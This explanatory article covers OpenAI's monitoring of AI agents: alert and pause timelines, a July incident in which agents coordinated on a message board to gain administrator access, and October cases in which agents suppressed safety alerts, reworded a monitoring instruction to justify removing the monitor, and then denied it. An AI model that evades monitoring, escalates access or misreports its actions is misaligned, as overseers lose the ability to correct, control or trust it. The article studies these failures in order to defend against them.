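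Before July, OpenAI mainly monitored the written reasoning of agents that its staff used for coding. It has since extended this monitoring to the training and testing of its leading models, and aims to cover every job in which a model can use tools. The monitors check for signs of deception, cheating, sabotage and attempts to get round safeguards.

When a monitor raises a concern, OpenAI aims to notify staff within 30 minutes. The most serious alerts page them at any hour. If staff can't establish within another 30 minutes that the alarm is false, they are expected to pause the activity. OpenAI is working on a system that would end a test automatically if nobody responds, and on tools to halt tests across the company by type of job, agent or task.

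If staff meet both targets, an hour passes between the warning and the pause. When the July board was new, agents posted roughly 400 messages an hour. The agents took nearly 13 hours to get from one Hugging Face worker to administrator-level access to a group of connected machines. An hour's delay would therefore have been short enough to interrupt the attack, though the agents could still have exchanged several hundred messages. That hour does not include the time before a monitor notices anything.

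OpenAI offers two estimates of how much difference its safeguards make, and both are its own calculations after the event. The first is that production settings can cut agents' tendency to compromise infrastructure more than 100-fold. The company's report attributes this in one place to the instructions and software of ChatGPT, and in another to preliminary experiments with those of Codex, its coding agent. It gives the ratio without the underlying rates, which matter a great deal when there are many instances. Suppose 5% of 20,000 agents would attempt a break-in without the safeguards. A 100-fold reduction lowers the expected number from 1,000 to 10, but the chance of at least one attempt is still

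1 − (1 − 0.0005)<sup>20,000</sup> ≈ 99.995%

and in July a single agent was enough to start the main message board.

The other estimate is that OpenAI's current monitoring would have caught the early activity and paged the security team more than a day before the breach. This is plausible, since the agents discussed their plans openly in their reasoning. But OpenAI improved its methods for detecting such behaviour after studying this incident, so the estimate is less informative about other kinds of attack. It also depends on staff stopping the test, which they did not do after the alert on June 27. The new rule about pausing addresses that weakness.

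Monitoring a model's reasoning also depends on being able to read it. Reid and colleagues point out that training for performance can make the reasoning harder for people to follow, and that Anthropic's system card for Claude Fable 5 discusses this problem.

In Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder*, Ajeya Cotra, one of the outside investigators, calls it a "losing battle" to focus only on securing test environments, because agents with the same motives will be much more capable in six months. OpenAI's plan also includes changes to training, such as teaching agents not to trust messages from unverified channels, and isolation still limits the damage if that training fails.

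### Agents that weakened their own monitoring

Events in October 2026 test OpenAI's monitoring better than its estimates do. *OpenAI's coding agents talked themselves out of being monitored* (Help Net Security, 2026) describes two cases from ordinary engineering work inside the company. In one, on October 3, a researcher told an agent running GPT-6.1 Sol not to post messages in the office chat. The agent first decided that the instruction did not apply to safety alerts, and its subagent warned against silencing them. The agent then reversed its decision and ordered the subagent to suppress them. The monitor kept recording its findings, but no person received an alert.

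On October 6, an agent running GPT-6 Astra was copying a feature from existing code. Another agent had told it never to disable the monitor. When it passed the job to a subagent, it weakened the instruction to keeping the monitoring "as appropriate". The agent and subagent then took this wording as permission to remove the monitor. When asked directly, the agent denied having done so.

OpenAI detected both cases on the day they happened, as Mynavi News' *OpenAIのAIエージェントが監視機能を無効化、指示を誤解して警告停止やコード削除* (2026) reports. That is a success for its oversight, but neither case reached the highest severity level, the only one that pages the security team immediately, and no system stopped either agent automatically. OpenAI had also seen several cases in which an agent under observation launched new work with monitoring turned off. The estimate of more than a day's warning holds only if monitoring covers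 any new work the agents launch and the alerts reach someone.

OpenAI has not established why its agents weakened their own monitoring. It suggests that the behaviour could be "benign" over-persistence, according to The Pulse of NH's *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* (2026). But it is also testing whether its models tend to avoid oversight and look for reasons to justify doing so, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI says its AI agents weakened internal monitoring system*.

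Developers don't need to know why an agent would weaken its monitor to prevent it from doing so. They can make sure the agent can't change the monitor. OpenAI has instructed the model that reviews its coding agents' actions to block attempts to disable monitoring. The company also plans to require a documented case that monitoring is adequate for each category of work, and to automatically end any job that doesn't meet this requirement. The automatic rule should be more dependable than the reviewing model, which could be persuaded by the same kind of reasoning that misled the agents.

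### Two sets of guidance

The Forum's brief and the report that Reid and colleagues wrote for the Australian government agree on many basics, including narrow permissions and several layers of defence. They differ mainly in the problem they start from:

| | Frontier Model Forum | Reid and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| **Main concern** | Attackers who mislead an agent, and agents that carry out a request in a harmful way | Failures that arise between agents, even if each works as designed |
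| **Memory** | It can carry false information from one task to the next | Agents need to distinguish verified files from generated ones and recheck facts against outside sources |
| **Human review** | People confirm high-stakes steps, but may click through without thinking | A company limits each reviewer's load and tests what reviewers catch |
| **Who acts** | Developers, customers, toolmakers and users each secure their own layer | The available controls depend on who governs the agents |

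The last row matters most for large groups. Reid and colleagues consider three situations: one organisation runs every agent, several organisations agree on a set of rules, or agents meet on the open internet with no common authority. A company can restore its own agents to an earlier state, but it can't force another company to return data or reverse a payment. On the open internet, nobody can order all the agents to stop. Most of the controls on instances described above therefore depend on one organisation running every agent.

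The Forum's advice is more useful for setting up a single assistant, and the Australian report is more useful for running many agents. Both offer expert guidance but don't measure how much their recommended controls reduce harm. Microsoft suggests measures for memory, including the share of memory operations that a company logs in full and the average time it takes to find and repair a corrupted memory. This time is a better indicator of whether a control works, since the logging share shows only whether one is in place.

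### Forbidding communication or making it visible

An operator can either ban communication between agents or give them a channel that staff can read. A ban keeps attempts independent, makes it harder for a bad idea to spread, and leaves less for people to review, but it also gives up the gains from teamwork. It works only to the extent that the operator can enforce it, as OpenAI found in July.

OpenAI does not consider communication between agents inherently a problem. It gives agents an official tool for working with subagents, which lets staff see which agents are working together. A visible channel can also restrict what agents send. Reid and colleagues recommend forms with fixed fields instead of free text. In their example, an assistant asks a booking agent for a trip to Sydney. If the request is free text, the booking agent guesses the missing details and buys a business-class ticket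 from the wrong airport, whereas an empty departure airport field on a form makes it stop and ask.

Forms suit routine work better than discovery. In a search for software flaws, the most valuable message may not fit any field on the form. Another option is to have software paraphrase messages before delivering them, which can remove many hidden signals but not all. Paraphrasing could also lose important details, such as a port number.

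Nobody has shown that agents with an official channel won't look for another. OpenAI's explanation of the July attack suggests that they might, since it believes that training with the official tool taught agents to seek out collaborators even when the tool was absent. However, most of the discussion on the July board concerned tasks that no model had solved. Agents might have had much less reason to use the board if they could have reported impossible tasks to a person and received credit for doing so.

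Reid and colleagues advise against training agents with rewards based on the content of their messages or on safety monitors' scores of those messages, because agents might learn to hide their communication instead of improving it.

Whether the operator should let agents communicate depends on why there are several. If one checks another's work, or if a test is meant to measure what each can do alone, communication defeats the purpose and the operator should block it. If the agents are building one program, they will have to exchange information, and giving them a channel that staff can read is safer than leaving them to find their own.

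Both policies require the operator to look for channels that it did not provide. Staff could give one agent a harmless marker phrase and search for the phrase in the contexts of agents that should have no contact with that agent. If the phrase turns up there, the agents have a connection that the operator didn't know about.
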